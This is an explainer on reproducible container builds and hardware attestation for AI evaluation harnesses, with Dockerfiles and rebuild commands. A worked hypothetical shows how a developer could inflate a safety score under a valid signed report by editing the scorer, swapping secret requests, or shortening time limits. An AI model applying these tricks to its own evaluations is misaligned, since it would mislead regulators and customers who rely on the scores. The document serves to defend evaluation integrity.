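# Reproducible builds and signed provenance for AI evaluation harnesses

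## Why an attestation hash needs reviewed source code behind it

A reproducible build turns source code into a program so that anyone who repeats the build with the same source, tools and instructions gets identical bytes. Provenance is a record of the source, dependencies, tools and build system that produced a given file. In ordinary software security, where both originated, they help users check that a downloaded program matches its publisher's public code. They now matter for AI evaluation too, because several research groups want to run safety tests inside protected hardware that signs a hash of the software it loaded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists, among the facts such hardware might verify, that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result. A regulator or customer could then rely on a published score without trusting the company that ran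 the test, but only if somebody can trace the signed hash back to source code that a competent person has read.

### The harness and the score

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its test tasks, runs its answers or actions, and grades the results to compute a score. Mistakes in the harness can change that score substantially. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made them impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive agent program to work through, the score rose to 95%. The guide does not separate the effects of these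 changes, so the grader's share of the 53-point gain is unknown.

Those were honest mistakes, but a developer who wanted a better score could make a similar change on purpose, and a small one could be enough.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 200 requests for help with something dangerous. The model refuses 148 times and complies 12 times, and 40 runs time out with no answer. The developer's publicly described scorer counts only explicit refusals as safe, which gives 74%. Then somebody edits one line so that a timeout also counts as a safe refusal, and the score rises to 94%, though the model, requests and transcripts are unchanged. The developer runs the edited harness in protected hardware and publishes the 94% with the hardware's signed report. An outsider has only that report to determine which scorer ran.

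### Digests, Merkle trees and signatures

The report identifies software with a hash function, which takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, the digest. The US standards institute NIST specifies the approved functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to the message will almost certainly change the digest, so the edited scorer has a different digest from the original. But the digest doesn't show what changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would also produce an entirely new digest, and nobody could tell from the digests which edit affected the score.

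Software usually consists of many files, and a Merkle tree covers all of them with one digest. The builder hashes each file, lists the digests, and hashes the list. With many files, the builder can make several lists and then hash a list of their digests, repeating this until one digest remains. Changing any file changes its digest and every digest above it, including the one at the top.

A container image, the usual package for an evaluation harness, works on this principle. It bundles a file system with the settings needed to run a program. OCI Playground's *OCI image spec* describes the open standard for these images, in which a document called the manifest refers to one configuration file and any number of file-system layers, each by its digest. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that the image's identifier is a hash computed from the hashes of the configuration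 and the layers. Editing one line of the scorer changes the layer that contains it, which changes the manifest and the image digest.

A digital signature ties a digest to a person or a device. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the message after signing, its digest changes and the check fails. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these bytes, but it is no evidence that the bytes are true or harmless.

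### What the protected machine signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a machine whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Early TEEs protected a single process and had little memory. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which has room for a complete harness and, increasingly, a large model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still identified the lack of support for several graphics processors at once as the central limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between processors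 and protects the model's weights, prompts and outputs throughout.

Isolation alone does not show what software a virtual machine is running. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) assumes that the customer trusts the cloud provider only to keep the machine running. Such a provider could try, among other attacks, to launch the virtual machine from a maliciously altered image. The processor therefore computes a launch measurement, a digest of what it loaded at the start, and later includes it in an attestation report. The report also has a 64-byte field that the software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data. A key specific to the chip signs the report, and AMD's certificate authority certifies that key. In remote attestation, a distant party checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with an expected one.

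In the invented case, the harness would hash its results file and put that digest in the 64-byte field, so the signature would cover both the software and the score. The AMD firmware copies the field without interpreting it and would sign the report whether the score was 94% or 74%. Readers therefore have reason to believe the score only if they know what the measured software does.

Schnabl and colleagues have built a working prototype of this kind of evaluation. They ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Their protocol produces an attestation that binds digests of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. Text generation cost about twice as much as on the same number of processor cores without the enclave. To meet their security goal of transparency, the operator has to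 publish the digests and the enclave's base image, with build steps that others can verify. In their setting, however, auditors share the test code only with regulators, to stop developers from preparing for the test, so the public can rebuild the environment in which the test ran but has to rely on the regulator's assessment of the test code.

### Who supplies the expected measurement

Remote attestation has a standard vocabulary. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, define the RATS architecture (short for Remote ATtestation procedureS) through a set of roles. These are the five that matter for a published score:

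| Role | What it does | In the 200-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The confidential virtual machine that ran the harness |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against reference values and endorsements | A checking tool or service |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The regulator or customer deciding whether to believe the 94% |
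| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that the verifier expects to see | The developer, unless others can work them out |

One party may hold several roles. An outsider with the right tool, for example, can be both verifier and relying party. People easily mistake the endorser for the reference value provider, but the roles are different. A chip manufacturer's certificate is good evidence that a real chip measured something. The manufacturer has never seen the scorer, so its certificate can't show how the scorer handles timeouts. Everything the outsider learns about the software comes through the reference value.

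That gives the provider of the reference value a lot of power. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if an attacker can modify the reference values, the integrity of the process is lost. In the example, the developer doesn't need to attack anything. It measures the edited harness and publishes that measurement as the reference value, and every check succeeds. In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, their slides for a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Malte Poll and Paul Meyer point out that any trusted software vendor can deliver the reference value of a malicious program. A confidential virtual machine contains firmware, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel as well as the harness, often from different suppliers, and each supplier has this power over its own part. Poll and Meyer add that building everything from source oneself only helps the person who does it. Everyone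 else would have to trust that person as they would any other vendor.

How much a verifier must trust the provider depends on what the provider publishes. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes three cases. If the source is open and the build is reproducible, a verifier can build the program and compute the reference value independently. If only the finished program or image is public, a verifier can still compute the value but can't link it to source code. If neither is public, the verifier can confirm only that something with this digest is running, and must trust the provider completely for the rest.

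Many evaluation harnesses are written in Python, and Python programs normally ship as readable text, so even if only the image were published, an inspector could open it and find the line about timeouts. The interpreter, the compiled libraries and the kernel underneath would still be opaque, and any of them could alter a score.

Publishing reference values in advance helps with the narrower problem of undisclosed changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public agency that scores grant applications with an AI model inside a TEE. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt and runtime. An independent verifier checks each report against the list, so the agency cannot quietly change the rules later. But the agency wrote the list even though it is the party under scrutiny,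 and if the approved runtime had a flaw from the first day, every report would still match.

### An identifier is not a description

This problem predates confidential virtual machines. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble examined an earlier technology, in which a security chip in a personal computer signed hashes of the software that had started up. They observed that the party requesting such a report rarely cares about the exact configuration. It wants to know whether the machine has some property, such as strict separation between processes, and this is difficult or impossible in practice to work out from the configuration. Imamura summarizes the problem in terms that suit evaluations well, calling a binary's digest "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee".

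Sadeghi and Stüble were partly worried about competition, because a film distributor that could not analyse every operating system might accept only the most common ones and shut out Linux. Their remedy also applies to evaluations. A trusted third party examines a configuration and signs a certificate stating that it has the desired property. The hardware still reports hashes, but the relying party can base its decision on properties. An auditor who reviews a harness and signs its digest acts as this third party.

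The remedy's weak point is that everyone has to trust the third party fully. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted its misbehaviour to be detectable, which requires more than a certificate. If the auditor approves a digest that nobody else can connect to source code, outsiders are trusting the auditor instead of the developer. That may be an improvement, since the auditor probably has less to gain from a high score, but outsiders still can't tell if the auditor read one version of the scorer and signed another, by accident or deliberately.

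Open source code and a repeatable build close that gap. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. Attestation identifies the running program, inspection establishes whether its source code deserves trust, and a rebuild connects the two. The paper acknowledges that few people have the skill or time to do this. A small number of capable users can do the work and publish their reference values for everyone else, as long as sceptics can repeat it.

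Without any of this, the outsider in the 200-task example can't tell whether the harness was edited. The original harness might produce a measurement beginning with 9c41, and the edited one a measurement beginning with e07b. Both reports have valid signatures from genuine chips. The developer publishes only one, and without a reference value the outsider has no reason to find e07b more suspicious than 9c41. Even seeing both would show only that something had changed, which could be a routine library update.

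### From the reviewed commit to the score

To make the string informative, someone has to connect five things: the reviewed commit, the image digest, the reference value, the reported measurement and the published score. A commit is a snapshot of a project's source code, identified by its own digest in a version-control system such as Git. First, a competent person must have read that exact snapshot, including the line that decides how the harness handles a timeout. Then each of the four links between the five things needs its own evidence.

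- **Reviewed commit to image digest.** The image must contain what the reviewed source produces, with the stated tools and dependencies, and nothing else. If the developer edits the scorer after the review, this link has to fail.
- **Image digest to reference value.** Someone must show which measurement a genuine machine reports when it starts this image with the stated firmware and settings. The two strings are normally different, because the hardware measures a starting virtual machine and a container image is only part of what runs there.
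- **Reference value to reported measurement.** The values must match, and the report must carry a valid signature from a genuine chip.
- **Reported measurement to published score.** The measured software must have computed this score itself, from the named model and all 200 tasks, and the report must be bound to that result. Otherwise a developer could attach a valid report from the approved harness to a number from somewhere else.

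## Which parts of an evaluation harness must be identified

A reviewed commit explains a score only if it covers everything that affected the score. In a harness repository, it usually covers only the code that runs the test. That code loads questions, container images and models from elsewhere, and each of them can change the score.

Several parts determine what the model sees. The task data are the questions or requests, often with the expected answers, and replacing hard tasks with easy ones raises the score. Prompts are the instructions around each task. A prompt that reminds the model to refuse anything dangerous will probably improve a safety score, even though the model is the same. If the model has to act as well as answer, it uses tools through an agent scaffold, which is code that passes the model's commands to a computer, controls how much of the output the model gets back, and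 determines when to stop. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that usually starts from a container image. An image without a compiler can make a programming task impossible. Some benchmarks ship these parts together. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a benchmark in which each task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script.

Time and memory limits matter because a run that hits one often counts as a failure. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, marks an overlong run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. A limit can also cut off grading. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software testing, one agent wrote so many tests that the harness used up its 1,800 seconds for scoring them and recorded all four of that run's bugs as not found. This happened once in 4,800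 runs, so it hardly affected the averages. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench set an eight-hour limit for every task in version 4.0 and then saw fewer timeouts and errors, but they don't report how much scores changed. A recorded limit may also not be enforced, as with the 8 GiB memory limit on the containers in *AOS-Bench* (2026).

The scorer turns answers into grades. For free text, it often uses a second language model as a judge, whose weights and instructions also affect the score. The tested model consists of its weights, the inference engine that loads them and generates text, and the sampling settings, which affect how random the output is. A model's name doesn't specify any of these. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 in their enclave, and it scored lower on the knowledge test MMLU than the 16-bit version they ran on a graphics processor with a different engine.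 They attribute the gap to numerical precision and to how much text the model could take in at once.

### How Inspect arranges the parts

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* guide, an evaluation is a "task" that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model or a complete agent. A task can also specify a sandbox and limits on messages, tokens, time or cost.

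The user names the model to test when starting the run, and can name a judge in the same way. If the user doesn't name a judge, Inspect's built-in fact-checking scorer uses the tested model to grade its own answers. The same task file at the same commit can therefore produce an independently judged score or a self-graded one, depending on the command-line arguments.

The scorer and the agent code run in Inspect's main process. Only work they request through the sandbox interface runs in the container, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide. To identify the evaluation, an outsider needs one digest for the sandbox image and another for whatever contains the main process.

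Inspect can fetch data and code when it starts or while it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset* reference lists local files, web addresses, Amazon S3 storage and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, as sources of task data. Specifying a commit for a Hugging Face dataset is optional. Another option lets a dataset run its own loading script on the evaluator's machine, so a change to the dataset can also change the code that runs.

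Sandbox images have a similar weakness. If the task folder contains no container configuration, Inspect uses the image `python:3.12-bookworm`. That name is a mutable tag, so the publisher can point it at a new image. The user can pin the image by adding its digest to the configuration. Inspect also injects helper programs into sandboxes for some tools, and some installations download these programs at first use. If the tested model or the judge runs on someone else's servers, the user receives only its text.

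Other tools have the same defaults. A sample configuration from NVIDIA for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, specifies a separate image for each task, all with the tag "latest". Meridian Labs' *Datasets* page describes a package that connects Inspect to a public registry of benchmarks. The package's default revision is also "latest", though users can supply a digest instead.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference, Inspect's log has fields for the Git commit, uncommitted changes, package versions, sampling settings and limits, including changes an operator makes to the limits during the run. The log identifies the dataset by name, location and sample IDs, and the sandbox by type and configuration file, but neither entry has a field for a digest. Some settings are also outside the code. For example, an environment variable sets how much command output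 the sandbox returns, 10 MB by default. The built-in sandboxes silently drop the beginning of longer output, so a scorer that reads it could grade an incomplete answer without raising an error.

### How far the score moves

Anthropic's guide gives only the total gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team then checked failed tasks by hand, accepted the model's answers on eight of them, and removed a ninth task because its data had disappeared from the web, which raised the score to 95%.

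Changing the scaffold first added 36 points, and the repairs then added 17. The repairs might have added less with the weaker scaffold, because many of the grading faults showed up only when a capable agent solved a task in an unexpected way. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for each of these scores. On the same leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code, so Claude Code isn't the better scaffold for every model.

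A larger experiment kept the tasks, scorers and resource budgets the same and changed only the scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models with four scaffolds (which they call harnesses) and averaged over four attempts per task. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, the model Kimi K2.7 scored 10.56% with Codex CLI, its worst scaffold, and 48.89% with OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long texts, MiniMax M3 scored 12.67% with Pi CLI and 87.00% with Codex CLI, its best scaffold. Each scaffold has its own prompts, tools and stopping rules, so the experiment can't show which of these caused a gap.

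Error messages wouldn't have exposed the weak combinations either. On ClawMark, another of their benchmarks, all 400 of Kimi's runs with Codex CLI finished normally but averaged 11.96 points out of 100, against 70.36 with OpenCode.

A scoring rule can change the score even when nobody has made a mistake. Schnabl and colleagues report 51.4% for their enclave run on MMLU, or 57.4% if they leave out the answers their program couldn't parse. Either rule is defensible as long as readers know which one produced the number. Deciding how to count timeouts in the 200-task example is a similar choice.

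Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) changed the scaffold for a given model and measured differences of 0 to 8 percentage points, most of which could be due to chance. Even when the setup is unchanged, single runs on SWE-bench Verified differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order under three scaffold settings.

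Even one scaffold with one model gives mixed results. Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 greatly on CORE-Bench. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. But the evaluation group METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over its own default scaffolds when it measured how long a task the model could complete (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). Each comparison used a different baseline scaffold, which may explain part of the disagreement.

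*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. Its estimates ranged from 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty. The CORE-Bench estimate is surprisingly high given how much Opus 4.5's result there depended on the scaffold, but a ranking can be fairly stable overall while one model moves a long way. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume in advance that a particular scaffold makes no difference.

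### Public, binary and secret parts

Benchmark maintainers already use version numbers to flag changes like these. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* policy requires a new number when a change to the scoring logic, data, prompts or parameters could make results incomparable. Terminal-Bench distinguishes changes to the agent's environment, which require everyone to rerun the test, from changes to the grading, which let them regrade saved runs instead. Every part should have a digest, because a digest changes whenever the part does, while a version number changes only if somebody notices the change and decides that it matters. Outsiders can learn more from a digest when more of the part is public.

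| Class | Parts that usually belong here | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public and rebuildable from source | Harness code, scaffold and scorer; open-source inference engine; published prompts, limits and sampling settings; public task data; task images with complete build instructions | Read the part, rebuild or hash it, and compare digests |
| Public but supplied only as binaries | Task images without build instructions; closed libraries under the inference engine; downloadable weights of the tested model or the judge | Download the part, hash it and test its behaviour, but not derive it from source |
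| Secret, so identifiable only by digest | Unpublished test requests and answers; private prompts or scoring code; weights of a closed model or judge | Check that the digest matches one that an auditor approved |

Text files such as prompts and settings need no build, but they belong with the rebuildable parts because an outsider can read exactly what the harness reads. Model weights belong with the binaries, even when anyone can download them, because hardly anyone could repeat the training and get the same bytes.

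A part can change class when its publisher releases more or less of it. A judge on another company's servers doesn't fit the table unless that company supplies a digest of the weights, because the harness can record only the name of the model it requested. Size matters too. Schnabl and colleagues had to transfer weights and datasets into the enclave after it had started, so a measurement of the starting image couldn't cover them.

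### The 200-task example with only the code identified

In the 200-task example, the harness and its scorer are public, and the auditor has read them. The task images are also public, but some are available only as binaries. The requests are secret because they are for dangerous help, and the developer also keeps the model's weights secret.

Suppose the outsider can verify only the harness code. The hardware's report shows 9c41, the measurement of the original harness, whose scorer counts only explicit refusals as safe. The developer hasn't touched that code. But the harness fetches its requests, task images and settings after it starts, and the developer controls all three. These invented results would all come with the same measurement:

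| What the developer changes | Refused | Complied | Timed out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 | 12 | 40 | 74% |
| Replaces the 40 requests that timed out with 40 that the model refuses | 188 | 12 | 0 | 94% |
| Adds a notice to the task images that such requests break the rules, which makes the model refuse the 12 it had helped with | 160 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| Shortens the time limit so that the 12 harmful runs can't finish | 148 | 0 | 52 | 74% |

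The new requests produce the same 94% as the edited scorer, but this time the auditor's review of the scorer does not help. The shorter time limit leaves the score at 74% but removes the 12 harmful answers from the results. Refusals are usually quick, whereas carrying out a dangerous task may take many steps, so a developer could plausibly find a limit that stops the dangerous tasks but not the refusals.

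An Inspect log would show the shorter limit but might not show the new task images, since the configuration file could have the same name as before. The dataset entry could also look the same if the new requests had the old IDs. The full log contains the text of every request, but the developer has a good reason not to publish 200 requests for dangerous help. The developer could also edit the log before publishing it, since it is an ordinary file.

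To expose all three changes, the harness would have to hash the requests, images and settings it used and put those digests in the results file that the hardware's signed report covers. The outsider could then compare them with the digests that the auditor approved. A mismatch in the digest of the secret requests would expose the swap without disclosing any of the requests. A match would show that the developer used the approved set, but the outsider would still have to trust the auditor's judgment that the set was a fair test.

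## How a container image is rebuilt bit for bit

The harness code, unlike the secret requests, is public, so outsiders can build the image themselves from the reviewed commit and compare its digest with the published one. But two builds of the same commit usually produce different digests even when nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch is not evidence that the developer edited the timeout line.

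### From files to an image digest

Most developers describe a container image in a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions such as "start from this base image", "copy these files" and "run this command". The build tool carries out the instructions in order and packs the files that each one adds or changes into a tar archive called a layer. If an instruction deletes a file from an earlier layer, the new layer contains a marker that hides the file, but the file stays in the image.

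The Open Container Initiative's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*, part of the standard for container images, requires layer archives to include each file's modification time, numeric owner and group, and access permissions along with its contents. Copying an unchanged file a minute later can therefore produce a different layer.

The build tool then applies the hash function SHA-256 at four points:

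```
DiffID        =  SHA-256(layer archive, uncompressed)
layer digest  =  SHA-256(layer archive as stored, usually compressed)
image ID      =  SHA-256(configuration file, which lists the DiffIDs)
image digest  =  SHA-256(manifest, which lists the image ID and layer digests)
```

The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Configuration* defines the DiffID and the image ID. The configuration file holds settings such as the start command and environment variables, and can hold the image's creation time and a dated history of the commands that made each layer. The *OCI Image Manifest Specification* describes the manifest. Both files are JSON, and changing even the optional spaces in either one changes its digest.

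Registries look images up by image digest, so a rebuild should reproduce that digest. If a rebuild matches only the image ID, the two images still unpack to the same files with the same settings, but they differ in compression or in the manifest.

### Why two builds differ

Dangerzone is a tool that processes untrusted documents inside a container, and its developers publish the image in reproducible form. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) starts with a two-line Dockerfile that installs the compiler gcc on a dated Debian base image. The team built it twice, about a minute apart, with the recommended timestamp settings, and got different digests. Five files differed, all logs or caches from the installation. The start time in one log was 09:58:37 in one image and 09:59:38 in the other.

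The timestamp settings worked, but they cover only some of the times in an image. `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is an environment variable that holds a time in seconds since 1 January 1970, and many build tools use it in place of the clock. People often set it to the time of the commit, which is the same in every copy of the repository. The US Defense Department's image pipeline does this for projects that turn on its reproducible mode, according to Iron Bank's *Reproducible Builds*.

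BuildKit, Docker's build tool, writes that value into the creation times in the configuration. According to BuildKit's documentation, files inside the image keep their own times unless the user also sets `rewrite-timestamp=true`. The Reproducible Builds project's guide *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* adds that this option is off by default because rewriting layers takes extra time. Docker's *Reproducible builds with GitHub Actions* sets only the variable in its examples, although it states that the variable covers file metadata. Neither setting changes a time that a program wrote as text inside a file, like the one in Dangerzone's log.

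The other causes need remedies of their own:

| Cause | How it changes the image | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File order | Two builders pack the same files in a different sequence | Use the same builder and version; sort file lists in build scripts |
| Build paths | A compiler stores the name of the folder it ran in | Build in a fixed folder, or replace the path with gcc's `-ffile-prefix-map` |
| Archive metadata | File permissions or owners differ between two machines | Set them explicitly when copying files |
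| Caches and logs | Installers save download caches, dated logs and compiled Python files | Turn them off, or delete them in the instruction that creates them |
| Unpinned base image | The publisher points a tag at a new image | Add the image's digest |
| Unpinned packages | The installer takes the newest version available | Install from a dated archive, or list the expected hashes |
| Compiler randomness | gcc puts random numbers in some internal names | Give it a fixed seed with `-frandom-seed` |
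| Embedded keys | Installing an SSH server creates new secret keys | Delete them during the build and create them when the container starts |
| Attached build records | The record contains the build's start and finish times | Publish the record separately from the image |

The problem in the last row affects people who are trying to be careful. The records described in Docker's *Provenance attestations* help outsiders see how an image was built, but each build produces a new record. When Docker stores that record with the image, it adds an index that lists both, so the index's digest changes with every build even if the image hasn't changed.

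*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) reports on 422 documented problems with ordinary Linux packages as of November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and paths for 16%. Container images have all of these problems, plus those that come from installing packages over a network.

Pinning a package's version doesn't pin its dependencies. The worked example in AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* pins the base image by digest and five packages by exact version, but not those packages' dependencies, which include the compiler. It also downloads every package from Ubuntu's live archive, which drops old versions when updates replace them. AWS gives the image ID that readers should get, but a later rebuild could fail because a pinned version is gone, or use a different compiler.

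Fixing a package by version number is also weaker than fixing it by hash. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* examines builds for SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. An early build from the messaging service Signal fixed its system packages only by version, which Trail of Bits thought placed more trust in Debian than necessary. Installing from a dated snapshot of the whole package archive fixes the dependencies as well. An auditor who can't edit the Dockerfile can give BuildKit a policy file that replaces a base image's tag with a digest or adds a checksum to a single download.

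Only the holder of a signing key can make signatures with it. SGX enclaves must carry their author's signature, so an outsider can't reproduce the complete file. The outsider can still reproduce the hash that the hardware computes, because it leaves out the signer. Container images avoid this problem if the signature is in a separate file.

### A Dockerfile for a Python harness

This short Dockerfile is for an invented harness that uses Git to apply a model's patches:

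```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
COPY . /harness
RUN pip install -r /harness/requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "/harness/run.py"]
```

Every line except the last can change the digest. The tag in the first line points to a different image whenever the publisher updates it. `apt-get` installs the version of Git that Debian offers that day and writes dated logs. `COPY .` copies everything in the folder, including notes and old results that aren't in the commit. `pip` installs the newest packages that `requirements.txt` allows, keeps a download cache, and compiles Python files into bytecode that contains timestamps by default.

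The corrected version is longer:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim-bookworm@sha256:<base image digest>
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
ENV DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
COPY --chmod=755 repro-sources-list.sh /usr/local/bin/
RUN repro-sources-list.sh && apt-get update && \
    apt-get install --yes --no-install-recommends git && \
    rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/* /var/log/* /var/cache/ldconfig/aux-cache
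WORKDIR /harness
COPY --chmod=755 requirements.txt run.py scorer.py ./
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --only-binary=:all: \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "run.py"]
```

`ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` makes the commit time available to the commands below it. `apt-get` ignores it, so the script `repro-sources-list.sh`, which Dangerzone also uses, first redirects `apt-get` to Debian's archive as it stood at that time. The clean-up has to be in the same `RUN` instruction as the `apt-get` commands, because deleting the logs in a later one would only hide them.

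`--chmod=755` sets the permissions explicitly because Git records only whether a file is executable, and its other permissions can differ between two copies of a repository. With `--require-hashes`, `pip` rejects any package, including a dependency, whose hash isn't in `requirements.txt`. `--only-binary=:all:` makes `pip` install prebuilt packages. Otherwise it might compile some of them in a temporary folder with a random name, which the compiler could store in its output.

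A second party needs the repository, the commit, the published image digest and the exact version of BuildKit that the developer used:

```sh
git clone <repository> harness && cd harness
git checkout <reviewed commit>
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --pretty=%ct)

docker buildx create --use \
  --driver-opt image=moby/buildkit:<version>@sha256:<builder digest>
docker buildx build --no-cache --provenance=false \
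  --platform linux/amd64 --metadata-file metadata.json \
  --output type=image,name=harness,push=false,oci-mediatypes=true,rewrite-timestamp=true .

test "$(jq -r '."containerimage.digest"' metadata.json)" = \
  "sha256:<published digest>" && echo "match"
```

The developer has to build with the same settings, apart from the image name and `push=true`. If the digests don't match, the diffoci tool can list the files that differ. An edited timeout rule would show up as a difference in `scorer.py`, which an outsider can open and read.

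How much a match can be trusted depends on the review, which has to include the Dockerfile and `requirements.txt`. A Dockerfile that downloads a replacement scorer and checks its hash would still produce the same image every time.

### A fixed environment and identical output

The commands above fix the build environment (the base image, the packages and the builder), but they don't guarantee identical output, so someone still has to test for it. AWS makes a similar distinction between a deterministic build, which gives the same output for the same inputs, and a reproducible one, which anyone can repeat elsewhere.

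Early projects relied mostly on controlling the build environment. Bitcoin Core's developers made their program reproducible in 2011, and Tor Browser's developers did the same in 2013, both using small, isolated build systems. Drexel and colleagues consider this approach valid, but say it makes builds slow, restricts which tools developers can use, and can't remove randomness from the tools themselves. Developers can instead change the tools and source code until only the stated inputs can affect the result. Most current practice combines the two approaches.

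Even a correct Dockerfile can produce different digests when the build tool changes, as Dangerzone's gcc image shows. After the team had redirected `apt-get` to the snapshot archive and deleted the logs and caches, BuildKit produced the same digest every time. Podman, another container tool, produced a different digest from the same Dockerfile, and diffoci listed 847 lines of differences, mostly in file order. On 20 February 2025 the BuildKit digest also changed, because release 0.20.0 had added one field to the configuration file, though the files in the image were the same. The team noticed because it rebuilt the image every night, and BuildKit's developers fixed the fault. If a developer had tested the image only once before publishing the digest, later rebuilders would have found a mismatch with no explanation.

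Fixing the build environment can also leave the environment itself hard to reproduce. The cryptocurrency project MobileCoin gives outsiders an image containing the tools to build its enclave. Trail of Bits expected that anyone who built this image from its Dockerfile would get a different hash, so outsiders have to use MobileCoin's copy and either trust it or audit hundreds of megabytes. A compromised compiler in such an image would give every rebuilder the same bad output.

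### What happens with ordinary Dockerfiles

Two studies from 2026 measured how often ordinary projects' images can be rebuilt. Neither looked at evaluation harnesses in particular.

For *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) identified 19,262 GitHub repositories with at least five stars and a Dockerfile changed in 2024, then drew 2,000 of them at random from four popularity bands. Solarin picked one Dockerfile from each and tried to build it twice on the same system. If the digests differed, Solarin rebuilt the image with `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` set to the commit time and file times rewritten.

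| Outcome | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Built successfully | 1,123 | 56.1% of 2,000 |
| Identical with default settings | 30 | 2.7% of those that built |
| Identical only after the timestamp changes | 209 | 18.6% of those that built |
| Still different | 884 | 78.7% of those that built |

Solarin also analysed 954 detailed comparisons of images that still differed. The paper doesn't explain why there are more comparisons than the 884 images in the main results. Timestamps or other metadata differed in all of the comparisons, file order or formatting in 78%, system logs in 43%, caches or databases in 37%, and compiled files in 20%. Developers could prevent many of these differences with a few extra lines, as in the corrected harness.

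Since both builds ran on one system, the study could hardly detect changes that take weeks to appear. The Dockerfile template that Solarin recommends doesn't prevent such changes. It removes logs and caches but starts from `python:3.12-slim` with no digest and installs the current Debian packages, so two builds on the same afternoon may well match, but a build next month won't. Another of Solarin's examples pins the web framework Flask to version 3.0.0 but doesn't pin Flask's dependencies.

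In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tested the effect of time by repeating 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. They ran each one in a fresh virtual machine less than two years later. Of these builds, 3,836 (72%) succeeded again, and a missing base image caused only 43 of the failures.

Researchers compared 1,116 original container images with rebuilt versions. None of the rebuilt images had the original hash, and only four matched the original in the contents of every file. In half of the pairs, more than 34.4% of the files differed. Among the 1,096 pairs for which the researchers could list the installed packages, 70 had the same packages in the same versions, and 573 had the same packages ignoring version numbers.

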